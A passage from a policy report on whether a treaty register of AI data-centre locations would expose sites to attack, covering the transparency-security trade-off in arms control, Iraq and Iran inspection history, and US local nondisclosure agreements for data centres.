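A capable intelligence service with all of this could plausibly find many sites in the range of 10,000 chips. But the list also suggests satellites and spies are not enough by themselves. Mandatory reports amount to a register, and a treaty would hardly need them if outsiders could reliably find every relevant site without them. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below what an outside observer could identify from power use or photographs.

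There is usually less to lose at small sites, so they do not always carry the most added risk. If the disguised site in the worked example has only a hundredth of the value, so that a successful attack causes a loss of 10 units, disclosing its address adds 0.095 units, slightly less than disclosing the address of the conspicuous campus. The most worrying entries are for sites that matter more than their size suggests, such as a modest facility that stores the weights of a leading model or one that a military command relies on.

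### What an official entry adds to a known location

If an attacker has already found a site, a register would most obviously help by confirming what the building does. Epoch AI estimates capacity from images, permits and models, whereas a register would contain the operator's own count, perhaps checked by inspectors. An attacker with few weapons, or one afraid of hitting the wrong target, would value that confirmation.

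Photographs reveal a site's buildings more easily than they reveal who uses them. An official entry that named a defence ministry as the main tenant would confirm the kind of allegation that Iran and Russia used to justify their strikes. It would help an attacker choose the site and defend that choice afterwards. Listing the customer could therefore do more harm than listing the address, at least for large sites.

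A complete list also lets an attacker compare sites, which can help considerably even when the list reveals no new locations. RAND found in 2004 that 13 of its 36 useful datasets were tools for analysing or comparing sites, and it thought these might help attackers choose a better target.

Suppose, in another invented example, that there are ten conspicuous sites that any attacker can find. A successful attack would cause 1,000 units of damage at each of nine sites and 5,000 at the tenth. All ten look alike from outside. Each site has a 0.02 chance of an attempted attack, and each attempt has a 0.5 chance of success. The total risk is 90 units for the nine ordinary sites plus 50 for the important one, or 140.

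The attacker now obtains a register with exact capacities and aims every attempt at the most important site. The expected number of attempts is still 0.2, but the risk rises to 0.2 × 0.5 × 5,000, or 500 units. The nine ordinary sites are safer, but disclosure has added 360 units of risk overall without revealing any addresses.

That is an extreme case. RAND found no compelling evidence that attackers try to choose the best possible target, and terrorists often take whichever one is convenient. A state at war has more reason to rank its options, because it may have enough missiles for several sites and wants the most effect from each missile. Public estimates already allow a rough ranking of the largest sites, so an official list would add harm by correcting those estimates and filling their gaps.

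### How far can the worked example be trusted?

The weakest assumption is that disclosure does not change the number of attempts. An entry might draw attention to a site that nobody had thought of attacking. If the chance of an attempt on the conspicuous site rose from 0.02 to 0.03, its total risk would rise from 9.9 units to 15, and the added risk would be 5.1 instead of 0.1. For a site that everyone can find, a small change in how attractive it looks matters far more than an increase in certainty about its location from 0.99 to 1.

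Disclosure could also make an attempt less likely. If the register showed that the site was less important than people had supposed, and the chance of an attempt fell to 0.01, disclosure would reduce the risk by 4.9 units. There is no good evidence on how often disclosure makes an attempt more or less likely, and the leaked Amazon list does not settle the question.

The example also has only one attacker. Real attackers differ, and those who most need an address to find the site are often the least able to attack it, so these differences partly cancel out. A state with satellites might have a 0.9 chance of finding the disguised site unaided and a 0.5 chance of success once it does. If the address makes finding the site certain, it raises the state's overall chance of success from 0.45 to 0.5, an increase of 0.05. A small group with few weapons and little training might have only a 0.05 chance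 of finding the site and a 0.05 chance of success once it does. The address raises its overall chance from 0.0025 to 0.05, an increase of 0.0475. If both are equally likely to try, the address adds almost the same risk from each.

An operator that knows its address is in a register might also pay for stronger protection. If that cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, the disguised site would face a risk of 8 units after disclosure, and the added risk would fall from 9.5 units to 7.5. The cost of the new protection should also be counted.

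An attacker's chance of finding a site unaided tends to rise over time as journalists, neighbours and researchers notice more. Epoch AI's coverage grew from 13 sites to 86 in about ten months. If outsiders would have discovered a site next year anyway, disclosing it today adds only one year of risk. This argument is weaker for a small, well-disguised site, which could stay out of public databases for as long as it operates.

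### Does public tracking weaken the case for leaving hardware details out?

In September 2024, fourteen months before Epoch AI launched its service, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues) proposed national registers of the most capable AI models. Developers would have to report each model's size, training data, computing power and security standards. They would have to provide only "general information" about the hardware.

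That fits two of its broader principles. A registry should require only the information its purposes need, and the government should keep the contents "pragmatically confidential and secure". An official who wants to know which models are powerful enough to regulate can work from the total computing power used in training and does not need the data centre's street address.

The public tracking of the past year weakens one reason for leaving out such details. If a free spreadsheet already gives the location of a huge campus, a confidential government file with the same location would help an attacker very little if it leaked. Fear of revealing the address of such a site should not deter a regulator who needs it for a specific purpose.

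The principle of collecting only what is needed still applies even when locations are public, because it never depended on the information being secret. A model register could also disclose which model runs in which building, which satellite images cannot show. An outsider who knows the locations of fifty AI data centres may not know which one holds the weights of a particular system. An entry linking the two would give a thief a place to start, even if all fifty addresses were public.

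## Why might a government refuse to disclose locations even when it wants an agreement?

A government can want an agreement and intend to keep it, yet still refuse to say where its facilities are, because their locations would help a rival attack them as well as verify compliance. The rival may be unable to promise convincingly that it will never use the locations for an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this kind of problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control in general.

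### Two conditions for a deal

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to be sure it hasn't. Let Norland, the invented country from the register example, be the state that might arm, and call its rival Estmark. Suppose that both would like to limit the training of very large AI systems. The argument then runs as follows:

- Without a deal, Norland keeps building, because a stronger Norland can demand better terms. Estmark builds in response, or attacks. Both bear costs that a deal would save them.
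- With a deal, Estmark rewards Norland for holding back and withdraws the reward if it catches Norland cheating. That deters Norland only if Estmark is likely enough to find out.
- If Estmark's own satellites and spies are good enough, Norland doesn't need to disclose anything.
- If they aren't, Norland has to file reports or admit inspectors. Estmark gets better at detecting cheating, and perhaps also at winning a war.
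- If Estmark would now gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, Norland can't trust it and refuses to open up.

Two conditions must therefore hold at once. Let t be how much Norland discloses. Estmark detects cheating with probability d(t). Norland gains G by cheating and loses C if caught. Estmark could gain a(t) by using the disclosed information in an attack, and it gains K by keeping the deal.

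Transparency: d(t) × C ≥ G

Security: a(t) ≤ K

This simplifies the published model, in which the security condition also includes what Norland could gain by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The logic is the same in both versions. Since d and a both rise as Norland discloses more, the transparency condition sets a minimum level of disclosure and the security condition sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

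### The two conditions at a data centre

Suppose Norland would gain 30 units by cheating and lose 50 if caught, so Estmark needs at least a 0.6 chance of detection to deter cheating. The deal is worth 40 units to Estmark. Norland has either a conspicuous civilian campus or a disguised site shared with its defence ministry. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the chances of detection are the same for both sites.

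| What Norland discloses | Chance of detecting cheating | Estmark's gain from attacking the campus | Estmark's gain from attacking the disguised site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 30 | 5 |
| Country and number of chips | 0.4 | 30 | 10 |
| Address | 0.5 | 31 | 45 |
| Address, with inspections | 0.8 | 35 | 70 |

Only inspections give Estmark enough assurance. At the campus, which satellites have photographed from the start, inspections raise the gain from an attack to just 35 units, so a deal is possible. At the disguised site, inspections raise the gain to 70 units, which is too high for Norland to be safe. Norland is safe there only if it discloses no more than the country and the number of chips, but Estmark would then detect cheating only 40% of the time, which is too little assurance for a deal.

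If disclosure caused no military harm, Norland could always disclose enough to make a deal work, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is so rare. For the same reason, a refusal to disclose is weak evidence of a plan to cheat.

They expect the trade-off to be mild when the restricted activity is large, slow and confined to a few civilian sites, and severe when it is small, quick and could take place on many military bases. Making the material for a nuclear bomb is a mild case because it needs big plants that are hard to disguise, while turning that material into a weapon is a severe one. A campus with 100,000 AI chips resembles the first case, but the small clusters that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cover are closer to the second.

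A government also can't take back the location of a hidden data centre once it has disclosed it, even if the agreement later collapses. This differs from the model, where a state that stops allowing monitoring regains the security it had before.

Models of AI agreements can leave out the security risk of disclosing locations. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long the United States and China could sustain a pause in AI development. In his illustrative example, both countries have reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they would have reason to cooperate for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and says that his model excludes the security risk of transparency. A government that also counted this risk would expect to gain less from the pause and might see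 no reason to enter it.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations body called UNSCOM inspected Iraq to make sure that it gave up its chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors also had to check that Iraq had abandoned its effort to build a nuclear weapon, which had come close to succeeding before the war. Iraq suspended all these programmes by 1996 and had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. But it had kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

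Washington had some reason to distrust Iraq, which had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years. The truth came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Since outside observation had failed, only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington.

Those inspections had to reach places Saddam needed to protect for other reasons. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved a site of this kind.

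Coe and Vaynman also report, citing a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Koblentz's article also describes captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing whether to give way to the inspectors, in which the officials worry that doing so would endanger the regime. The evidence about targeting is weaker. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections of the palaces would have revealed how Saddam's guards protected him, and that Washington could have passed this on to his enemies, but this doesn't show that anyone used inspections to plan an attack.

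Coe and Vaynman go further and deny that Iraq resisted because it had something to hide. They say there would have been no war without the trade-off. That seems too strong, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which would have given it a second reason to dislike permanent inspections.

The closest parallel for data centres is a site that has two uses. The United States had little need for inspectors to tell it where Saddam's palaces were, and he was concerned about what they would see inside. Iraq is therefore better evidence that governments fear inspections than that they fear disclosing locations.

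### Iran after the strikes of 2025

Iran is a closer parallel. In June 2025 Israel, and later the United States, bombed nuclear plants that Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of the enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. The record of what followed is fairly clear:

- During the attacks the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed to this, according to the IAEA (2025).
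- By 3 September 2025 Iran had sent no accounting reports on its nuclear material since the attacks. It had let inspectors into only one of the sites they normally visit, the Bushehr power plant, as a later IAEA report from 2025 states.
- On 9 September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Iran declared it terminated after the agency's board passed a resolution that November (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).
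- The United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites again in 2026. In late October Iran was still blocking access to most of its sites, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026).
- In the quarter before the board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only Bushehr, which the strikes had not damaged (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, sites).

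Iran has also disclosed a facility's town but withheld its address. Shortly before the war, it told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, in Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) dates the declaration to 12 June 2025 and says that inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. A joint Western statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), says that Iran had still not given the agency the plant's precise location by September 2026.

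Iran and Western governments disagree about the reason for Iran's refusal. Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out.

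Iran's explanation fits the security condition well, since two countries have bombed its declared sites and might do so again. But Iran would also keep inspectors out if it wanted to hide its highly enriched uranium, about 440 kilograms of which remain unaccounted for. It may also be withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in 2026.

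No public evidence shows that Iran's declarations led the bombers to the plants. An Iranian opposition group had exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence services knew about the one at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, so the declarations probably added little risk. Disclosing the location of the Isfahan plant could add more, if foreign intelligence services don't already know where it is. The strikes also showed other governments that declaring a site and admitting inspectors does not protect it from attack.

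### When a declared site could be a target

AI may make the trade-off worse, because rivals could have a strong reason to attack data centres even in peacetime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain lasting dominance or risk losing control of a very powerful system. They argue that this threat would make each side hold back, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The possible responses range from covert interference to strikes on data centres, although they think strikes would probably be unnecessary.

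A list of the sites that hold a country's best AI chips may also be a list of sites that a rival will one day want to disable. Engineers can't remove this problem by designing a more discreet inspection. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) distinguishes the information that verification requires from the extra things an inspector might notice. A well-designed sensor can keep the extra things hidden. But if an agreement requires states to reveal their military bases to inspectors, no technology can stop the rival from getting a list of targets, and the same holds if it requires them to reveal the addresses of their data centres.

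Both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions become harder to meet as AI grows more important. A secret training run would bring a bigger advantage, so the rival needs more disclosure to deter it. Disabling the other side's data centres would also be worth more, so a government can safely disclose less. But the deal may also become more valuable if both governments fear losing control of their systems, so the overall effect is uncertain.

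Hendrycks and colleagues favour more transparency. A state that can see which data centres run ordinary consumer services does not need to sabotage all of them to be safe, and it can use the threat of sabotage to press for inspections. Disclosure could therefore reduce the risk to most sites. But it does little to protect a site that houses a project that rival states fear, and a government that relied on such a site would have the most reason to withhold its location.

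This is a forecast by three authors, and governments may never behave this way. The attacks on data centres in 2026 came during wars that had started for other reasons. But a government that finds the forecast plausible may refuse to disclose a site even if its rival has no plan to attack.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Scher and Thiergart warn that inspecting AI data centres, or even tracking their chips, may be much harder in military installations because sensitive information could leak. They suggest keeping AI data centres separate from military installations. That would be easier for new buildings than for existing ones, and harder still where the armed forces rent space in a commercial cloud.

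A government might refuse because it fears espionage. According to Vaynman, American and Soviet arms-control inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and both governments quietly accepted it. A government that discloses an AI site should expect the same, with the added risk that spies could steal a model.

A government might refuse in order to protect its companies' commercial secrets. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the American side worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about its industrial processes. An AI company might similarly fear that inspectors would learn how it organises a large training run. This is mainly an objection to inspections, and a company that shows its campus on its own website can't easily use it to object to disclosing the address.

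A government may want to hide its weakness. Britain opposed inspections of its forces between the world wars partly because they would have shown how little it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. A government that had exaggerated its AI capacity would have a similar reason to keep inspectors from counting its chips. Withholding only the addresses wouldn't help, because the total would be embarrassing even without them.

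**Sovereignty and law.** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists several pressures on nuclear negotiators, including respect for sovereignty and privacy rights and a wish to avoid passing new laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do.

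Less exact entries in the register would help a government most if it wants to protect a hidden site from attack and espionage, and least if it objects to foreign oversight on principle. Negotiators therefore need to find out which objection a government has before they offer it a vaguer register.

### Did states accept worse in nuclear arms control?

Baker argues that location disclosure shouldn't be an insurmountable obstacle, because states have accepted "similar or worse" in the nuclear case. Nearly every country agreed to disclose the locations of its nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases while each had thousands of weapons aimed at the other. Baker considers a difficulty manageable if some nuclear verification system faced one at least as great and was still adopted and successful.

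Baker's argument strongly rebuts the claim that rivals would never exchange such information, but it is weaker as a prediction because Baker looked at treaties that states had signed. Coe and Vaynman also studied negotiations that failed, including several in which inspections were the main obstacle. Baker's argument also depends on preparation, especially of inspection methods that don't expose what the chips are doing. Baker acknowledges that governments will probably tolerate less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they treat AI security as a lower priority.

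The nuclear powers' disclosures may also have revealed less than they seem to. Satellites could already monitor missiles in fixed silos reliably, so an official list added little to what the other side knew about their locations. Coe and Vaynman's account of the intermediate-range talks supports this. Those missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites at night, so monitoring them required more than satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty became possible after American officials designed narrower inspections and Soviet leaders decided that these posed little military risk.

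Hidden forces may also have made disclosure easier to accept. Listing a submarine's home port doesn't reveal where it is at sea. Even if the Soviet Union had destroyed every base on the American list, submarines could still have struck back, so the list was of limited use for a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues use similar reasoning when they suggest that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile launchers. This explanation is an inference from how the forces worked, and evidence of the negotiators' own reasoning would be more convincing.

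Most countries that declared nuclear energy plants had no nuclear weapons, so hidden forces can't be the whole explanation. These countries probably accepted disclosure because a power station is hard to hide and they didn't expect anyone to bomb it. Iran's experience may make other governments less confident that their facilities won't be bombed.

An AI agreement might leave states without a hidden reserve comparable to nuclear missile submarines. States can keep copies of a model's weights somewhere safe, but the copies are of limited use without enough chips to run them. A treaty that required states to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would leave them almost no chips they could lawfully keep at undisclosed locations. A treaty that covered only the largest sites might be easier to accept because states could keep smaller ones secret, but they could also use those smaller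 sites to cheat.

Baker's history suggests starting with limited verification. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a comparable first step for AI, in which the United States and China would tell each other the locations of their major data centres in preparation for later verification. Major sites are the easiest to find from outside, so this exchange would add little risk, but it would also be weak evidence of whether either government would disclose a hidden site.

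### Could better analysis make states share less?

Better technology should help, since a rival that can see more from outside needs less disclosure, and Vaynman agrees that such improvements make agreements more likely. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts this but adds that the AI systems that help a monitor detect a forbidden training run can also work out secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is.

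Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, describes a loop in which a government that fears such inferences restricts the data it shares, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. Better analysis restores some of the rival's confidence, but it also makes it harder for the government to predict what else its data will reveal. The government then assumes the worst and shares still less while the rival asks for more, so technically better monitoring can make an agreement less likely.

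Domestic politics can make a government's demands for access grow faster, because nobody can calculate how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive checks. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible, which would push their government to demand more access.

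Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what the other side collected and kept. He doubts this will stop every leak, and says nobody has yet shown it would work against a state. Such monitoring also can't hide a facility's address from an inspector who has to go there.

He argues for this loop from arms-control history, and nobody has measured how strong the effect would be for AI. It probably matters little for the largest campuses, which outsiders can already find, but it could matter much more for small, disguised sites. A government might be willing to name the region that contains one because today's analysts couldn't find the building from that, but a rival can keep that information and search again with better tools in five years, when the data centre will probably still be there.

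## What is lost when locations are kept from the public?

A government that hides a facility's location from a rival usually has to hide it from its own citizens too, because a foreign intelligence service can read anything the public can. How much the public loses depends on who wants the information and how exact it has to be. In the American disputes of 2025 and 2026, secrecy agreements mostly hid who was building, how much water and power the site would need, and what the company would get in return, often until officials had made their decision. The address was seldom the main information missing.

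### Who uses location data?

| User | Typical question | Least exact location that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Will the generators keep me awake, and can I object in time? | Address or plot of land |
| Local planners | Do the zoning rules allow it, and is there enough water? | Address or plot of land |
| Grid planners | How much new supply will the region need? | Regional total |
| Grid operators | Which line feeds the site? | Grid connection |
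| Fire crews | Where are the entrances and the generator fuel? | Building |
| Journalists | Who owns the site, and did officials follow the rules? | Address |
| Researchers | How much electricity do data centres use? | Regional or national total |
| Researchers | How much does this site pollute? | Address |

Residents, journalists and independent researchers depend on publication to learn where these facilities are, because nobody can tell all of them privately, as they could the power company or the fire service.

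Residents use an address mainly to take part in planning decisions. In California, an environmental review describes the harm a project could do, and anyone can read the findings and object or sue (KPBS's *New California law requires environmental analysis before data centers can be built* (2026)). The review needs a particular site because noise, for example, depends on how near the homes are. One developer in the Imperial Valley designed a huge complex to match local zoning rules so that it would need no review, but the City of Imperial sued and a judge ruled against him. In Gilroy, Amazon negotiated with city staff for years and began building a $2 billion data centre with little public input. A law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 requires future developers to complete an environmental review before building a data centre.

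Local governments need figures about a data centre as well as its address. Another of the new laws bars California's cities and counties from approving a data centre until its developer submits a water assessment and a plan for shortages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026).

How much location detail people managing the grid need depends on the task. Delaware's House Bill 233, as described by Delaware News, makes large users such as data centres the first to lose power in an emergency unless they generate their own. The utility needs to know where each one connects to cut its power, but someone forecasting demand for the next decade only needs totals. California has told its Energy Commission to set up a registry process for data-centre operators (KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center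 regulations* (2026)). Planners could use a record like that even if the public never saw the addresses.

### How common are secrecy agreements?

According to the University of Mary Washington, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent freedom-of-information requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found that 25 of 31 localities had signed at least one nondisclosure agreement with a data-centre company. This is the best figure available, but it doesn't show what share of projects had an agreement, because a locality that signed once counts the same as one that signed for every project.

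Evidence from elsewhere is patchier, since reporters tend to look where residents are already angry. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) mentions dozens of localities where residents complained of secrecy. In Wisconsin, at least four communities signed nondisclosure agreements, and some projects advanced for more than a year with little or no public disclosure (Construction Owners, *Wisconsin Communities Kept Billion-Dollar Data Centers Secret*, 2026).

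Some agreements hid the developer even from the people who signed them. Annie Harala, a county commissioner in Minnesota, signed one without knowing that it concerned a Google data centre in Hermantown, and she now supports a ban (FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'*). Officials and consultants had been writing to each other about the project, code-named "Project Loon", for more than a year, according to records that Route Fifty (2025) describes.

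Developers give commercial reasons for this secrecy. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce argues that landowners raise their prices once they know who is buying (FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*). The Uptime Institute adds that secrecy can help developers win better subsidies or play locations off against each other (*Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use*, 2026). Economic development agencies have long signed similar nondisclosure agreements for other industries. Bonds replies that a project that could use as much energy as a county deserves more scrutiny than a warehouse (FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*).

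### The dispute in Rapides Parish

*NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026), an NPR investigation published by WLRN, traces one of these deals in central Louisiana. Applied Digital, a Dallas company, wanted to build a campus on 300 acres near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people. The first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 H100s.

- **December 2024:** Members of the state's economic development agency sign secrecy agreements with the company.
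- **Late 2025:** Residents hear rumours. When they ask, officials stay silent or tell them that the details are confidential.
- **January 2026:** Members of the local board that is negotiating the deal sign too. In all, the signers include every member of that board, at least five state senators and the parish assessor.
- **23 April:** The board approves the deal at a public meeting, with little discussion.
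- **May:** The state announces the project.
- **June:** Residents confront the board and the company at a town hall.

At the town hall, officials and company representatives said an outside study had found a negligible effect on the environment, but acknowledged that they would not release it. Everyone in the room knew where the site was, but without the study, residents had to trust the parties who wanted the project. Residents had needed the information before April, when the board could still have asked for changes or turned the project down.

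Susan Bourgeois, who runs the state agency, says companies would not negotiate without such agreements and that signing them brings more people into the discussions. Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, says his main reason for using them is securities law. The company is publicly traded, so an official who talked about an unannounced campus could unknowingly break insider trading rules. But he concedes that the practice "just feels sneaky to people".

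The president of nearby West Feliciana Parish chose not to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the final contract for a $10 billion data centre on its website. Residents still worry about noise and water, but they can read what their officials agreed to. This case undermines the claim that large projects can't happen without secrecy, though it doesn't prove that every developer would accept the same terms.

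Applied Digital's reason for secrecy would justify silence until the company announced the project, but not withholding an environmental study afterwards. No one in NPR's account of the dispute said that the secrecy protected the site from attack.

### Which legislatures have restricted the agreements?

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed bans by August 2026, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure for data centres, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. She attributes the slow progress to opposition from business groups. The outcomes so far vary widely:

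- **Delaware:** The bill forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities to sign agreements that would keep the public from information about data centres of 100 megawatts or more (Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026)). It passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3 in June (LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026)), which sent it to the governor.
- **New Jersey:** The Senate passed a ban in October (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026)).
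- **Pennsylvania:** A bill had passed the House but not the Senate when Spotlight PA (2026) reported on it in August. That month Governor Josh Shapiro banned the agreements for agencies he oversees.
- **Florida:** Lawmakers dropped a proposed ban, and companies may still keep their plans quiet for a year (Sexton (2026), in *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*). The law firm Carlton Fields notes one tightening: data centres can no longer get a second year.
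- **Utah:** A ban stalled in the Senate.

Some companies have acted before the legislatures. Microsoft gave up secrecy agreements with local governments in March 2026, followed by Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena (2026) points out in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that these pledges don't always bind partners and contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

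Delaware's 100-megawatt threshold is roughly the power that 70,000 H100s need, so its ban covers conspicuous campuses but not small, disguised sites. A legislature can restrict the agreements without exposing the facilities with the best case for secrecy.

### When security becomes a pretext

If commercial secrecy becomes harder to defend, some developers may cite security instead. For example, News From The States reports that an amendment to a North Dakota bill would still let agencies sign secrecy agreements for anything state law already treats as confidential. Where state law protects security details, a developer could try to argue that a water study counts as one.

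A claim that a site's water and power use must stay secret for security would be hard to dismiss because it could be partly true. Those figures do help an outsider estimate how many chips the site holds. But they also show residents whether their wells or electricity bills are at risk, and people who can't see the records can't easily tell whether the claim is honest. Withholding the address can also hide that a site is too close to a school or on a flood plain.

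Secrecy could also hide a breach of the rules. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines. The company had applied for a permit for 15. The group and local officials disagreed over whether temporary turbines needed a permit at all, but the dispute would not have arisen if the group hadn't known the data centre's location.

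The best-known American warning about security claims comes from a plane crash. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the claim without reading the report. The families obtained a declassified copy about half a century later. It contained a good deal about poor maintenance but very little about secret equipment. A federal appeals court declined in 2005 to call the claim a fraud, partly because ordinary details of the aircraft might once have been sensitive. Even people who had read the report could disagree about whether the secrecy had been a pretext.

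### What would an independent review involve?

Somebody other than the developer, and other than the agency promoting the project, would have to read the whole document. For a secure AI compute facility that person would probably need a security clearance. The review could then go through the file item by item:

1. What could an attacker learn anyway? If a satellite photograph shows the cooling plant, there is little reason to withhold a description of it.
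2. Would a less exact version do? Residents can judge the effect on their water supply from a rounded annual figure.
3. Does the item reveal a breach? If so, it goes to the enforcement agency, even if the location stays secret.
4. When does the claim lapse? A reason that holds before construction may not hold once the building is visible from the road.

The reviewer would publish the decision with as much of the reasoning as possible, and residents could appeal. American freedom-of-information law already contains parts of this procedure. A judge may read withheld records in private, and agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. But judges often defer to officials on national security, so a reviewer with technical knowledge might examine their claims more closely than a court would.

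If Applied Digital had cited security as a reason for secrecy in Rapides Parish, a reviewer could have released the study's findings on water, noise and emissions and held back any floor plans.

A review also needs consequences for security claims that fail it. Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), the bill that stalled, would have voided the nondisclosure agreements it prohibited and required governments to publish them. Residents could have sued to enforce these rules, according to an AI-generated summary from the Better Utah Institute. The bill had no procedure for judging security claims, but a legislature could attach similar penalties to failed claims.

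### Does a national list matter if the neighbours already know?

One reply to the case for openness is that nobody can hide a large site from its neighbours, because it needs permits, a grid connection and hundreds of construction workers. Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, told a conference in November that the workers tell the whole town, which makes a data centre the "worst kept secret ever" (Saxena). If so, neighbours lose little when a national list omits the site, but the omission also gives little protection, because an attacker can find the site as easily as the neighbours can.

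This is largely right about location. Sites that use more power tend to be more visible and to place a greater burden on the public, so secrecy usually harms residents least where it protects a site most.

But people can know that something is coming without knowing what it is. Residents of Boyce heard rumours for months but couldn't find out about the water, the power or the tax break. They would have learned little more from a national list of locations. They needed to see the local documents before the vote.

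The reply is also weaker for people who study the whole country. A journalist comparing tax breaks across fifty counties can't rely on local word of mouth. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes signed agreements with developers as difficult to find, even for researchers who went looking. Public trackers of large sites fill part of the gap, but they depend on permits and other local records.

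The public therefore loses little from a confidential national register as long as those local records stay open. The danger is that officials will start withholding local records too. A county clerk might refuse to release a permit, for example, because the same address appears in the federal register. A register law could prevent this by stating that only the register's own copy is secret and that planning, water and pollution records remain subject to the usual rules.

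## What can aggregation hide, and what can no longer be checked?

A government that keeps a register's entries confidential can still publish less exact figures from it. It can combine the figures for several sites, round them, delay their release or shift each site's published location by a random distance. All these methods make the figures harder to check, and they hide little if outsiders can work out the missing details from satellite images, permits or local newspapers.

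### Regional totals and minimum group sizes

A regional total gives the number of chips in each province and nothing about any one site.

If a province has only one site, the provincial total is that site's chip count. With two sites, each operator can subtract its own count from the total to learn its rival's. Statistical offices therefore set a minimum group size, often three, and publish nothing for smaller groups. With three sites, two operators would have to pool their figures to work out the third's.

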